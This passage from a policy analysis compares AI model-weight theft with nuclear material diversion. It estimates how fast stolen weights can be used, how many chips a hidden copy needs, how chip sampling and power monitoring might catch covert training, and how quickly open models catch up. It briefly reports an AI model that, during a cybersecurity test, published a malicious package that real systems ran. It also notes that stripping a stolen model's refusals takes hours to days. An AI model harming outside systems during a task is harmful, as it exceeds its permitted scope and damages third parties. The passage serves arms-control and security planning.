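| Weights with code, with refusals | Load, retrain and test | 3 hours to 4 days | Measurements on smaller models, scaled up |
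| The same, when the task needs extensive training | As above, then train for one field | 10–100 days on 1,000 chips | Calculation from OpenAI's assumed budget |
| Weights without code | Rebuild the program, then as above | Days to months | Judgement |
| Partial copy | Replace the missing part, then as above | Days to months for a small gap; up to a full training run for a large one | Judgement |
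| Outputs for distillation | Train a student model | 1–2 days to several weeks, usually for a weaker model | Calculation for the low end, judgement for the high end |

The estimate for a partial copy is the weakest. Some developers have considered giving users part of a model and keeping the remaining layers on their own servers. Attackers can easily rebuild small hidden parts of small models, according to Casper and colleagues, but researchers do not understand well how the difficulty grows with the size of the model or the share missing. Until they do, inspectors should be careful about treating 90% of a file as harmless.

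For distillation, the low end is the time needed to train the earlier student model with 10 billion parameters, which would be about 33 hours on 100 H100 chips running at half their maximum speed. A developer who starts from an existing open model and wants only one new skill could finish sooner. This row excludes the time the holder needs to collect the answers, which may be much longer than the training time.

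Under a strict reading of the IAEA's worst case, the row for weights without code would not apply, because a state that diverts its own model already has the code, and probably a version without refusals. With both, it would need less than an hour to start using the model, compared with 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal. A well-prepared thief who takes a version with refusals might need a few hours to four days.

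No experiment has measured this whole sequence on a stolen trillion-parameter model, and in practice something usually goes wrong. A program may fail on unfamiliar chips, or retraining may damage the model in ways that take days to notice. The IAEA's estimate of the conversion time for metal leaves out similar mishaps, yet Los Alamos seems to have met it in 1945.

### Whether physical steps are the real limit

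Biology provides the strongest reason to doubt that hours or days matter. A model can generate instructions for a procedure in seconds, but people still have to obtain materials, grow organisms and repeat failed experiments. If that takes six months, it hardly matters whether the model was ready after three hours or three weeks.

The best evidence for this objection is a randomised trial in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes it as the largest and longest trial of whether language models help beginners with complex laboratory work. It found that good results on written tests may exaggerate how much a model helps in the laboratory. Participants with and without access to the models rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn sterile technique or how to recognise healthy cells by watching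 someone. The trial used models from mid-2025, so today's much stronger ones might do better, but they would still explain manual skills mostly in words.

This is a good reason not to say that a stolen model gives a beginner a biological weapon within days, but it is less convincing for a state. Under the IAEA's assumptions, the state would already have a laboratory, trained staff and tested procedures, and would lack only the model. It would still have to test any new design after the model produced it, but it could skip most of the preparation that slows a beginner.

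The problem with taking the worst case this far is that a holder that can use the copy quickly may not become much more dangerous by having it. A state with everything except plutonium still cannot build a plutonium bomb, but a state with an excellent laboratory and experienced weapons scientists could probably do much of its work without the model. A better prepared holder can use the copy faster, but in biology it may also gain less from it. A beginner might gain more from a model that could really teach laboratory skills, but would take months to act on the advice.

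The objection is weak for entirely digital uses. The simulated network attack involved no physical work, and many attempts could run at once. A real attack would take longer if the attacker first had to find a way in or avoid active defenders, but a state hacking agency may already have access to its targets and be waiting for a better tool.

A copied model could also start helping with AI research as soon as it was running, even if the results took months to appear. Banerjee considers an unreleased model worth stealing if it could greatly speed up the thief's own AI development. This research needs no laboratory for growing organisms, and the model's ordinary refusals would rarely get in the way.

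An agreement could reflect these differences by recording why each model is on its list. A model listed for hacking or AI research would get a time to use of hours or days. One listed only for biology could have a longer total time, with the laboratory work shown separately so nobody mistakes it for a delay in getting the model ready. If a model is dangerous in several fields, inspectors should use the shortest time.

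## The hardware needed to run a copy or train a new model

These times assume that the holder already has chips, which suggests counting chips instead of models. Removing a chip from a building leaves one fewer there, so a material balance works. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 500 and ships 200. If inspectors then count 10,284 chips instead of 10,300, they know that 16 are missing.

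Scher and colleagues' draft agreement relies on accounts of this kind. Each country would register its larger clusters of AI chips by location, type and serial number, and update the register at least every 90 days. It would announce any transfer two weeks ahead, and broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had overseen their destruction. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) roughly estimates that inspecting chips in data centres would cost governments about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

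The parties would still have to decide how many missing chips matter. That number differs between running a stolen model and training a new one, because running a model depends first on memory, while training depends mainly on speed.

### How many chips hold one copy

An AI chip works at full speed only on numbers in the fast memory next to its processor. An H100 has 80 GB of this memory, so engineers have to spread the one-terabyte model over several chips. The weights alone need at least 13 chips, since 1,000 GB divided by 80 GB is 12.5. Thirteen chips leave only 40 GB for everything else, including the intermediate results stored for the text processed so far. Sixteen chips, or two standard servers of eight, leave 280 GB.

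Sixteen H100s are also the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered, so an unregistered cluster could just hold one copy, or two at half a byte per parameter. They based the limit on training time. They calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, where reporting starts, and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. They also wanted a limit that very few private individuals would exceed. They measure clusters by speed alone because they think speed matters more than memory, which is reasonable for training but not for running a copy.

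They want their draft in force before any model is dangerous enough for a single copy to matter. They accept that once such a model exists, governments will have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. A custody rule is meant for that situation, so its drafters cannot simply borrow the limit of 16.

Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, which makes the problem worse. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists clusters that stay within the limit:

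| Cluster | Speed in H100-equivalents | Memory | Copies of the one-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16 | 1,280 GB | 1 |
| 16 GH200s | 16 | 2,304 GB | 2 |
| 50 A100s (80 GB version) | 15.8 | 4,000 GB | 3, with room to work |

Rahman would require registration of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory (1,280 GB). The GH200 and A100 clusters would then have to be registered. This change is meant to make secret training harder, but an unregistered cluster could still hold one copy of the one-terabyte model. To exclude that copy, the limit would have to be below 1,000 GB, or below 500 GB to exclude a version at half a byte per parameter. A limit below 500 GB would require every university department with a single eight-H100 server, which has 640 GB, to register it. Rahman considers the exemption of such servers an advantage of the higher limit.

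### What Kimi K3 needs

This arithmetic can be checked on a real model, Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls it by far the largest model with public weights when Moonshot AI announced it in July 2026, at almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the weights, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. Most of its layers are divided into 896 "experts", and each token passes through 16 of them.

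This design saves computation but not memory. The chipmaker AMD (2026) explains that every expert has to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones. At half a byte per parameter, the weights would take 1,400 GB. The actual file is 1,561 GB, partly because some of the weights are stored more precisely. Holding the weights in memory would therefore take 20 H100s, four more than the draft agreement would allow without registration.

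H200 chips, however, are as fast as H100s and have 141 GB of memory each. In a post on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, a user described running Kimi K3 on 16 of them. The model took 13 minutes to start and then wrote 16.8 tokens a second for one request, or about 147 a second in total for 54 requests at once. The cluster counts as exactly 16 H100-equivalents, so it would not have to register under the draft, but it would under Rahman's memory limit because it has 2,256 GB.

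AMD ran the model on only eight of its MI355X chips, which have 288 GB of memory each. These chips are much faster, and eight of them count as about 20 H100-equivalents under the draft's formula, so their owner would have to register them.

Larger models would make the limit of 16 more effective. scaling01 repeats a rumour that Anthropic's Mythos has 10 trillion parameters. If so, its weights would take up 5,000 GB at half a byte per parameter and need 63 H100s, more than the cluster of 50 A100s could hold. A limit that is too loose for today's public models might be about right for the largest closed ones, at least until someone compresses them or distils them into smaller models.

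### One copy or a thousand agents

Some harms require only one running copy of a model. A team planning to break into a particular network, or a weapons laboratory consulting the model as an expert, may never ask it more than a few dozen questions at a time.

Making 22 attempts would give Kimi K3 about a 90% chance of completing the simulated network attack described earlier. The 16 H200s generated about 80 tokens a second in total when handling roughly that many requests. If each attempt requires the model to generate a million tokens, which is a guess, the chips would finish all 22 in just over three days, plus the time needed to read the results of each step. Even so, for this kind of harm the significant quantity of chips is the number needed to hold the model.

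Other harms, such as searching the software of thousands of companies for weaknesses or automating a large part of AI research, would take many agents working at once. Agents on the same chips can share one set of weights, so each extra agent needs more memory only for its own context.

From AMD's figures, 1,000 agents using Kimi K3, each keeping 50,000 tokens of text in view, would need about 1,140 GB of memory for their notes. Adding the weights brings the total to 2,700 GB, or the memory of 34 H100s. The constraint would be memory rather than speed, because if each agent wrote six tokens a second, the calculations for writing would take little more than the full power of one H100. By the same reckoning, 10,000 agents would need about 162 H100s, less than five times as many, because they share the weights.

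This is a lower bound because it assumes that the software wastes no memory and stores nothing twice. The user's cluster was far less efficient. After loading the weights, its 16 H200s had room for only about 309,000 tokens of text, enough for six such agents. A thousand agents would need 167 clusters like it, each with its own copy of the weights.

| Use of Kimi K3 | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
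| One copy, serving a small team | 16 H200s | User's test |
| 1,000 agents, perfect use of memory | 34 H100s | Calculated from AMD's figures |
| 1,000 agents, in separate clusters of 16 | 2,672 H200s | Scaled up from the user's test |

A professional system would need somewhere between 34 and 2,672 chips. The hosting company Northflank reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more for serving customers. A state with good engineers could probably get close to the low end, so inspectors should plan for dozens of chips rather than thousands. But Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

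### Training a new model in secret

A state that cannot steal a model can try to train one on chips that inspectors do not know about. The time this takes is

time = operations ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation).

An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a training run achieves, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40%, the formula gives these times:

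| H100s | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate two years instead of five for 16 chips because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit precision, which doubles the speed. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. An inspector planning for the worst case should use their figure.

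A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation, whether a state uses many chips briefly or a few for years. That number of chip-hours would make a fairly good significant quantity for secret training. It also leads to a timeliness goal, which is to find missing chips before the run ends. Inspectors have about a month if 1,000 chips are missing, but only three days if 10,000 are.

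The weakness is that the chips do not have to be in one place. Rahman's simulations suggest that a developer could link many small, unregistered clusters over ordinary internet connections and exceed every training threshold that governments have set or researchers have proposed.

### Inspecting a sample of chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) introduced the idea of catching forbidden training by inspecting a random sample of chips. Chinchilla is a language model from 2022. Under Shavit's scheme, built-in software on each chip would pause the chip at random moments and save a fingerprint of whatever part of a model was in its memory. The developer would keep a complete record of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the weights.

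Inspectors would then choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the developer would have to produce a training record that leads to it. The two sides would confirm the record by re-running parts of the training, using methods that keep the data and model confidential. The record would show how large the run was and whether it broke the rules.

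The number of chips to inspect in each round is

s = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q × r) × (M ÷ T).

Here p is the desired chance of detection, q is the share of the owner's chips used in the forbidden run, and r is the chance that a chip saved at least one fingerprint since the last round. M is the number of days between rounds, and T is the length of the run. Apart from the last factor, the formula is much like the IAEA's formula for sealed cans.

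An owner of 10,000 H100s might use some of them for a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations that lasts 30 days. Shavit assumes that chips run at full speed, about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the run needs 386 chips, and q, the share of chips used, is 3.9%. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, r, the chance that a chip used in the run saved at least one, is 95% over the month. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors have to check 62 chips a month, or 0.6% of the total. This is far less than the 44% needed in the plutonium store, because a large training run leaves evidence on hundreds of chips.

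The owner gains little by training more slowly on fewer chips. A run on 16 of the 10,000 chips would take about two years, during which inspectors would visit about 24 times. Checking about 63 chips per visit would give them a 90% chance of catching the run before it ended. A fingerprint from the first 10²⁴ operations does not prove a violation, since the developer might have stopped at that limit, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the permitted size.

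Shavit estimated that it would take 232,000 chip inspections a year to find training runs of about 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector did 1,000 inspections a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The IAEA had about 280 in 2021.

Sampling works much less well against a hidden copy. Shavit suggests that chips could also save fingerprints of models they are running but not training. If a copy runs on 16 of the 10,000 chips for a month, inspectors have to check about 1,500 chips, rather than 62, for a 90% chance of finding it. If it runs for only a day, most of the 16 chips will save no fingerprint, and checking all 10,000 gives only an 80% chance. Shavit's scheme does not cover the spread of finished models, and Shavit concedes that people could copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer graphics cards.

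### What later proposals changed

Shavit's plan needs chips with special security features. Hundreds of thousands of chips already in use in 2023 lacked them. Later proposals rely more on inspectors and on equipment outside the chip. Scher and Thiergart would start with people counting chips and installing cameras, then add remote location checks once the technology is secure enough. They would track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips and several modest data centres can work together as one.

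Inspectors would rely on chip-hour accounts like those described earlier, rather than look for patterns that identify a forbidden training run. They would check the declared work by re-running a sample of it in a building that both sides trust. No such building exists yet. Caps on traffic between groups of chips would add a second barrier to training.

Scher and colleagues go further and would move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and list this measure only for Scher and colleagues' draft. It is the most intrusive option, but it lets inspectors begin with existing chips. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring built into chips is probably two to five years away.

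### Rented chips and misused data centres

A thief can rent chips instead of buying them. At the $4 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 16 H100s cost $64 an hour. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how a developer could divide a training run among several cloud providers and keep each part below the reporting limit, much as money launderers split up bank deposits.

Scher and colleagues reply that rented chips in member countries would be in monitored buildings, whoever the customer was. Members could also stop outsiders from renting them. This is a good answer for training if inspectors combine all the providers' records, but a weaker one for a stolen copy, because renting 16 chips to run a model is ordinary business. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers automated filters that would examine every request to an AI model and every response. Because running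 a model takes relatively few chips, these filters would give high confidence only if they covered virtually every relevant cluster, and users might still disguise their requests. Many companies would also object to inspectors' software reading their work.

A state could instead hide forbidden work in a data centre that it has declared. Power measurements may catch some of this, because training on many chips repeats the same cycle of calculation and communication, which makes power use rise and fall in a regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a power meter outside the chips can detect this pattern when someone hides training among declared inference. Within a day, the method catches most attempts to hide a long training run, although varying the amount of real work in each cycle makes it less effective. A hidden copy that only answers questions would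 not produce this pattern.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes a broader approach and compares the current flowing into a chip with reference recordings of the declared work. An alarm shows only that the chip's activity didn't match the declaration, so inspectors still have to find out whether it was training or something else, such as a weather simulation. A legitimate job that is missing from the reference recordings can also set off the alarm, and if the recordings accidentally include training, the monitor cannot detect it.

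*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the operator prove a cluster ran no undeclared work, using a record of all data entering and leaving it. This could in principle reveal a hidden copy as well as hidden training. Like the other methods, it covers only clusters that inspectors know about and does not detect secret chips.

### Thresholds that shrink

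More efficient training would steadily weaken any fixed limit on chips. At the rate of progress cited earlier, 16 H100s could do a year from now what 48 can do today. To keep the same level of control, the agreement would have to lower its limit to about five H100s after one year and two after two years. After three years, a single H100 would be over the limit. Scher and colleagues accept that no tolerable inspection system could remain effective for more than a few years under these conditions, which is why they propose limits on research. The agreement's technical body could also lower the chip limit, for example to eight.

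Shavit was less worried about efficiency, arguing that society most needs time to adapt to the newest abilities, and that models with those abilities will probably still need very large training runs. This may be true of the frontier, but it does not address the risk from a model that was at the frontier three years ago and is still dangerous.

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), if small clusters became a serious danger, governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters. If that failed, they could allow only smaller ones, which would require a more intrusive search. Internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might disguise it, and intelligence agencies could search for secret projects. Rahman is more optimistic about employees reporting a project than about network monitoring, because someone who runs hundreds of small sites has to buy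 more chips and hire more staff than someone with one large data centre, and any of those staff could report it.

That argument does not apply to a stolen model, which needs only one small site and a few engineers. Better compression would make the site even smaller. If engineers could compress the one-terabyte model to a tenth of its size and keep it useful, its weights would fit on two H100s.

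## How quickly a copied model is overtaken

A model that fits on two chips is easy to hide, but its holder may not stay ahead for long. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so 8 kg of it loses only about 12 grams in 50 years, and the IAEA does not have to consider whether missing plutonium has become obsolete. A copied model does not wear out either, but developers keep releasing better ones. Once anyone can download a model that is just as good, the copy no longer gives its holder an advantage.

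Catch-up time is how long openly downloadable models take to match a given closed model, one that its developer keeps on its own servers.

### Measurements of catch-up time

The research organisation Epoch AI measures catch-up time with an index that combines many tests, and its *Open-weight models* adds a later result for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, are government institutes that test models themselves. AISI reports its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compares scores on twelve security tests.

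| Source | Date | Subject | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months (6 under a stricter rule) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General ability of one model | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | November 2026 | Hacking | About 8 months (range 5.4–10) |

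For the October 2025 figure, Epoch AI drew one line for the best score of any model over time and another for the best open model, then measured the horizontal distance between them. It counted an open model as having caught up if the remaining difference in scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counted as catching up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 points to GPT-4's 126. The average gap was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Sometimes there was no gap, as when Meta's open Llama 3.1 was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

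In May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day of the year and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months, or six if the open model must score higher than the closed one. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with 151.6 points, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. Under the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind on its first day, and the gap grew by a day every day until a better open model appeared.

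AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated network attacks, including the 32-step one described earlier, it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has only a few. In its internal tests of models from 2025, open models had been 6 to 10 months behind closed ones.

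Epoch AI's hacking figure comes from an index of about fifteen tests, which mostly measure how well a model can build exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). Lbath and colleagues fitted parallel trend lines to the record scores of closed and open models and measured the time gap between them.

The measured gap depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on AISI's short tasks and about eight months behind in CAISI's evaluation. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, beat two leading American models at finding known software flaws, which would suggest no gap. But it trailed both at building exploits, which is closer to what an attacker needs.

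In 2026, open models were also roughly eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions are secret, compared with four to six months on public ones. Epoch AI thinks their developers may tune them more aggressively to public tests. Some of the difference may be an artefact, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that do not always set them up well. Even so, an inspectorate should give more weight to the secret tests, since a thief needs a model that works on problems nobody prepared it for.

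Results on real software suggest a longer delay still. Lbath and colleagues looked for the first documented cases of AI systems finding and confirming real flaws without human help. Open models did this about ten months after the first system of any kind, and took about 14 months to do it with expert accuracy. These figures are upper limits, because a model counts only after someone has tried it on real software and published the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of open models on prominent tests.

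### Models that are not public yet

Most of these measurements start the clock when a closed model is released. Developers use and test their models internally before that, and a thief could take one during this period. The thief's lead is then

remaining lead = time until release + catch-up time − transfer time − time to use.

If someone steals a model three months before its release, and open models take four months after the release to match it, the lead is seven months, not counting any delays. Epoch AI cites unreleased models as one reason its estimate may be too low. Some models are available to only a few customers for months. For example, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability.

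Keeping a model private can also slow developers trying to match it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains that companies with less computing power can keep up partly by copying published ideas and partly by distillation, which is impossible if they cannot query the model. It adds that the gap could also widen because Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and because leading companies can use their best models to speed up their own research.

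Catch-up time also depends on whether companies keep publishing their weights. Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed models, and Meta has wavered. If every Chinese company stopped publishing, the measured catch-up time would grow even if their models were as good as before. For a state with strong AI companies of its own, it is therefore better to compare the copied model with the best model the state can already use, including unpublished ones. The United States and China would each have to estimate how good the other's best model is, and no public index covers models that outsiders have not tested.

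*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the gap between release dates from the time a particular actor needs to find a substitute, and both from an actual attack or defence. A state with its own data centres can find a substitute much faster than a small criminal group can.

### Advantage over rivals and capacity for harm

In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who directs the Meselson Center at RAND, says he thinks whether stolen weights lose their value when better models appear depends on what the thief wants. In economic or strategic competition between countries, being overtaken matters, although a theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. His main concern is misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has built a better one.

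Banerjee is more doubtful about the value of a theft. Another government might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, but they would be worth little more than open models if those were only a couple of months behind. The thief would also struggle to earn money by selling access to the model, because the original owner has more chips and lower costs. Banerjee makes exceptions for misuse and for unreleased models that would speed up AI research.

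Nevo and Banerjee disagree less than they seem to, because they compare the copy with different things. Nevo compares it with newer closed models, which an attacker may be unable to use. Banerjee compares it with open models, which the attacker could download instead. Neither makes the copy less dangerous, but once an equal open model exists, the theft no longer adds to what the attacker can do. Given the measurements above, Nevo's "years of advantage" now looks too long for a thief who can run the best open models, though it is plausible for one who would otherwise have to train a model alone.

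Even a lead of a few months can produce lasting gains. Nevo describes the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers thought to work for Russian intelligence used a software update to install backdoors in the networks of 18,000 organisations and had about 14 months of undetected access. An attacker who used a stolen model to gain similar access could keep it long after open models had caught up.

A thief can also preserve a lead by using the copied model for research. Banerjee imagines a model that makes AI research five times as fast. A thief who used it for four months would do 20 months' worth of work and so gain 16 months. This optimistically assumes that the speed-up applies to all of the research and that the thief has enough chips for the experiments. But even with a much smaller speed-up, the research gains could last after the copied model itself is overtaken.

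Better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of training a model to a given level, so more people can afford it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls this the access effect. The same improvements let the biggest spenders build better models than before, which the paper calls the performance effect. Dangerous abilities therefore tend to appear first in the models of a few large companies and later in many others.

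Pilz and colleagues report that the price of chips for a given amount of computation has halved about every two years. If the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model also falls by two-thirds a year, as in the estimate cited earlier, the total cost falls by a factor of about 4.2 each year. Nevo gives an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4. At that rate of decline, training a model to match it three years later would cost about $1 million.

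Until an ability spreads, those who have it first can use it for defence, for example by finding and repairing software flaws before attackers with weaker models discover them. For this reason, AISI calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time".

Four to seven months is a short time to fix software flaws and install the fixes. Lbath and colleagues studied 1,417 security advisories and found that the median time software makers took to fix a reported flaw was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. They also cite research showing that a fix can take more than six months to reach 90% of a business's computers. Together these delays come to more than nine months, so a flaw that defenders report on the day a model is released could remain on some computers for longer than the whole catch-up time. Many flaws last longer still. When finders sent reports in bulk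 to outside maintainers, only 5 to 26% were fixed.

Defences do improve, however. The number of publicly recorded flaws more than doubled in 2026. Among severe flaws of known age, finders also reported those at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often between July and October as in 2025. Each repair leaves a stolen hacking model with one less way in, so the model can become less harmful even if its file never changes. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where a better model might not find a cure for something a weaker model helped design. A copy with dangerous biological abilities could stay dangerous for as long as someone has the chips to run it.

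### Comparing transfer time with catch-up time

The table gives the remaining lead if a thief starts copying on the day of release and can use the model as soon as the transfer ends. It starts from a lead of four months for general ability, six and a half for hacking, and nine for secret tests.

| Transfer time | General ability (122 days) | Hacking (198 days) | Secret tests (274 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
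| 2 days | 120 days | 196 days | 272 days |
| 20 days | 102 days | 178 days | 254 days |
| 200 days | None (78 days late) | None (2 days late) | 74 days |

A two-day transfer preserves almost all of the model's advantage. A 200-day transfer, the slow leak in the earlier example, ends well after open models have caught up in general ability and at about the same time as they catch up in hacking. This supports Rinberg and colleagues' idea that a slow enough leak may deliver a model that has lost most of its value.

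But this result depends on which tests are used and when the leak begins. On secret tests, the thief would still have about two and a half months before open models overtook the copy. If the leak began three months before release, the thief would also have 13 days left in general ability and 89 in hacking. A data centre that limits its traffic so that a leak takes 200 days is therefore relying on the theft starting late and on open models improving at their usual speed.

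The table also covers only the thief's advantage over people who use open models. If nobody publishes an equal model, a copy that arrives after 200 days can do as much harm as one that arrives after two days, except where defenders have used the time well.

### How a training cap slows the ageing

An agreement that worked could undermine this protection. Copied models lose their lead because other people keep training better ones. If an agreement slows or stops that training, existing copies keep their lead for longer, and a transfer time that was once safe would become too short. This is an inference from how the measurements work, not a published finding.

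Epoch AI's index gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. The best open models were on average 8 points behind in early 2026. The best score of any model has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without the step-by-step reasoning introduced then. If open models improve at the same speed as the frontier, the time they need to make up 8 points is 8 divided by the yearly gain:

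| Yearly gain | Time to make up 8 points |
|---|---|
| 14 points | 7 months |
| 6 points | 16 months |
| 3 points | 32 months |
| 0 | Never |

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose the ban had started when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or 66 times the limit. If the computation needed for the same ability falls by two-thirds a year, a legal training run could match GPT-5 after about 3.8 years. Without a ban, the open model Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5's score within eight and a half months.

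The estimate of 3.8 years may be too long, because followers often need less computation than leaders. Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly below GPT-5 in January 2026, was trained with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Based on that figure, a legal training run could reach the same level after about 1.6 years. But the draft's limits on research would lengthen both estimates. Even with checks on the model's answers, the owner of the one-terabyte model would have to cut outgoing traffic from 1,000 GB to about 140 GB a day to make a leak take 3.8 years instead of 200 days.

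The effect depends on who slows down. If only the leading companies pause, the others can keep catching up, and a copy of a leading model loses its advantage about as quickly as before. Axios reported in August 2026 that some American companies were delaying releases over security risks while Chinese companies kept improving the hacking skills of their open models. Pilz and colleagues think voluntary pauses would work only while few developers have the dangerous ability. During a long pause, falling costs would let more developers build models with that ability unless governments coordinated and closely supervised computing.

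If an agreement limited training to the level of today's best models, followers would probably close the gap, because they could legally train up to the limit and the leaders could no longer move ahead. Under a much lower limit, nobody could legally train a match for an existing closed model until methods had improved enough to do so within the limit. A stolen copy of that model would therefore be most valuable under the stricter agreement, giving governments and criminals more reason to steal one.

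During a pause, defenders could keep repairing software and preparing for biological attacks while the most dangerous models stayed the same. A copied hacking model might therefore become less harmful even as its lead over open models lasted longer. An agreement would need to review the model's lead and the state of defences separately, since a longer lead calls for stricter limits on transfers and better defences might allow looser ones.

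### When anyone can download an equal model

A secret copy loses all its advantage when someone publishes an equal model, but the danger then spreads to many more people. In July 2026, AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability it had seen in Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Anthropic's partners first got access to Mythos Preview. In a comparison by Anthropic that Lbath and colleagues cite, GLM-5.3 built complete working exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's estimate of a 6–7 month lag for GLM-5.3 suggests the match was closer on some tests than on others.

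Anyone who had stolen Mythos Preview to build exploits would have lost most of their advantage that day. Epoch AI then used GLM-5.3 to create working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, starting from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. The publication of GLM-5.3 gave this ability to everyone with enough chips or the money to rent them, rather than to a single group, as a theft would have.

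Publication is also practically impossible to reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but cannot recall copies already downloaded. Defenders benefit from open models too. During an attack in July 2026, Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse the attackers' files because commercial models had refused to do so.

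A rule based only on a model's lead would treat a stolen copy as harmless once an equal model was public, so a state caught with a copy could clear itself by publishing the weights. An agreement should instead treat publishing a listed model as a more serious violation than keeping a secret copy, even though inspectors would have nothing left to recover.

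## How soon a loss must be noticed, and what noticing can still achieve

When inspectors report missing plutonium, other governments can still respond, because for a while the material is only metal. They can demand it back, impose sanctions or threaten force. The alarm comes in time if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to a weapon.

A state that takes plutonium metal needs little more than the conversion time of 7 to 10 days to make it into weapon components. Monthly inspections may not reveal the loss until that time has passed, and Cochran argued that even faster detection would leave diplomats too little time. Governments have more time if the state takes spent fuel but has no plant to process it. If a crude plant takes four to six months to build and conversion takes another one to three, the state needs at least five months. If inspectors notice the loss after three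 months, governments have at least two months to respond.

### Two deadlines for a copied model

A theft of model weights has two deadlines. The stop deadline is the moment the transfer finishes:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < transfer time.

Until then, the owner can disconnect the servers and leave the thief with part of a file. The use deadline comes later, when the thief can put the copy to work:

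time to detect + time to decide + time to prepare < transfer time + time to use.

Once the transfer has finished, nobody can be sure of recovering every copy, because the thief may already have made more. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives a small example of how quickly copies can spread. During a test, a model put a malicious software package on a public website. The site's security system removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

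Missing the stop deadline by a minute is as bad as missing it by a month. An owner should aim to stop the theft well before then, since a thief might be able to rebuild a small missing part of the file. Missing the use deadline is less serious, because a software repair in the third month still blocks attacks in the fourth. Preparing for the thief in particular makes sense until open models catch up with the stolen one, when everyone will need the same defences.

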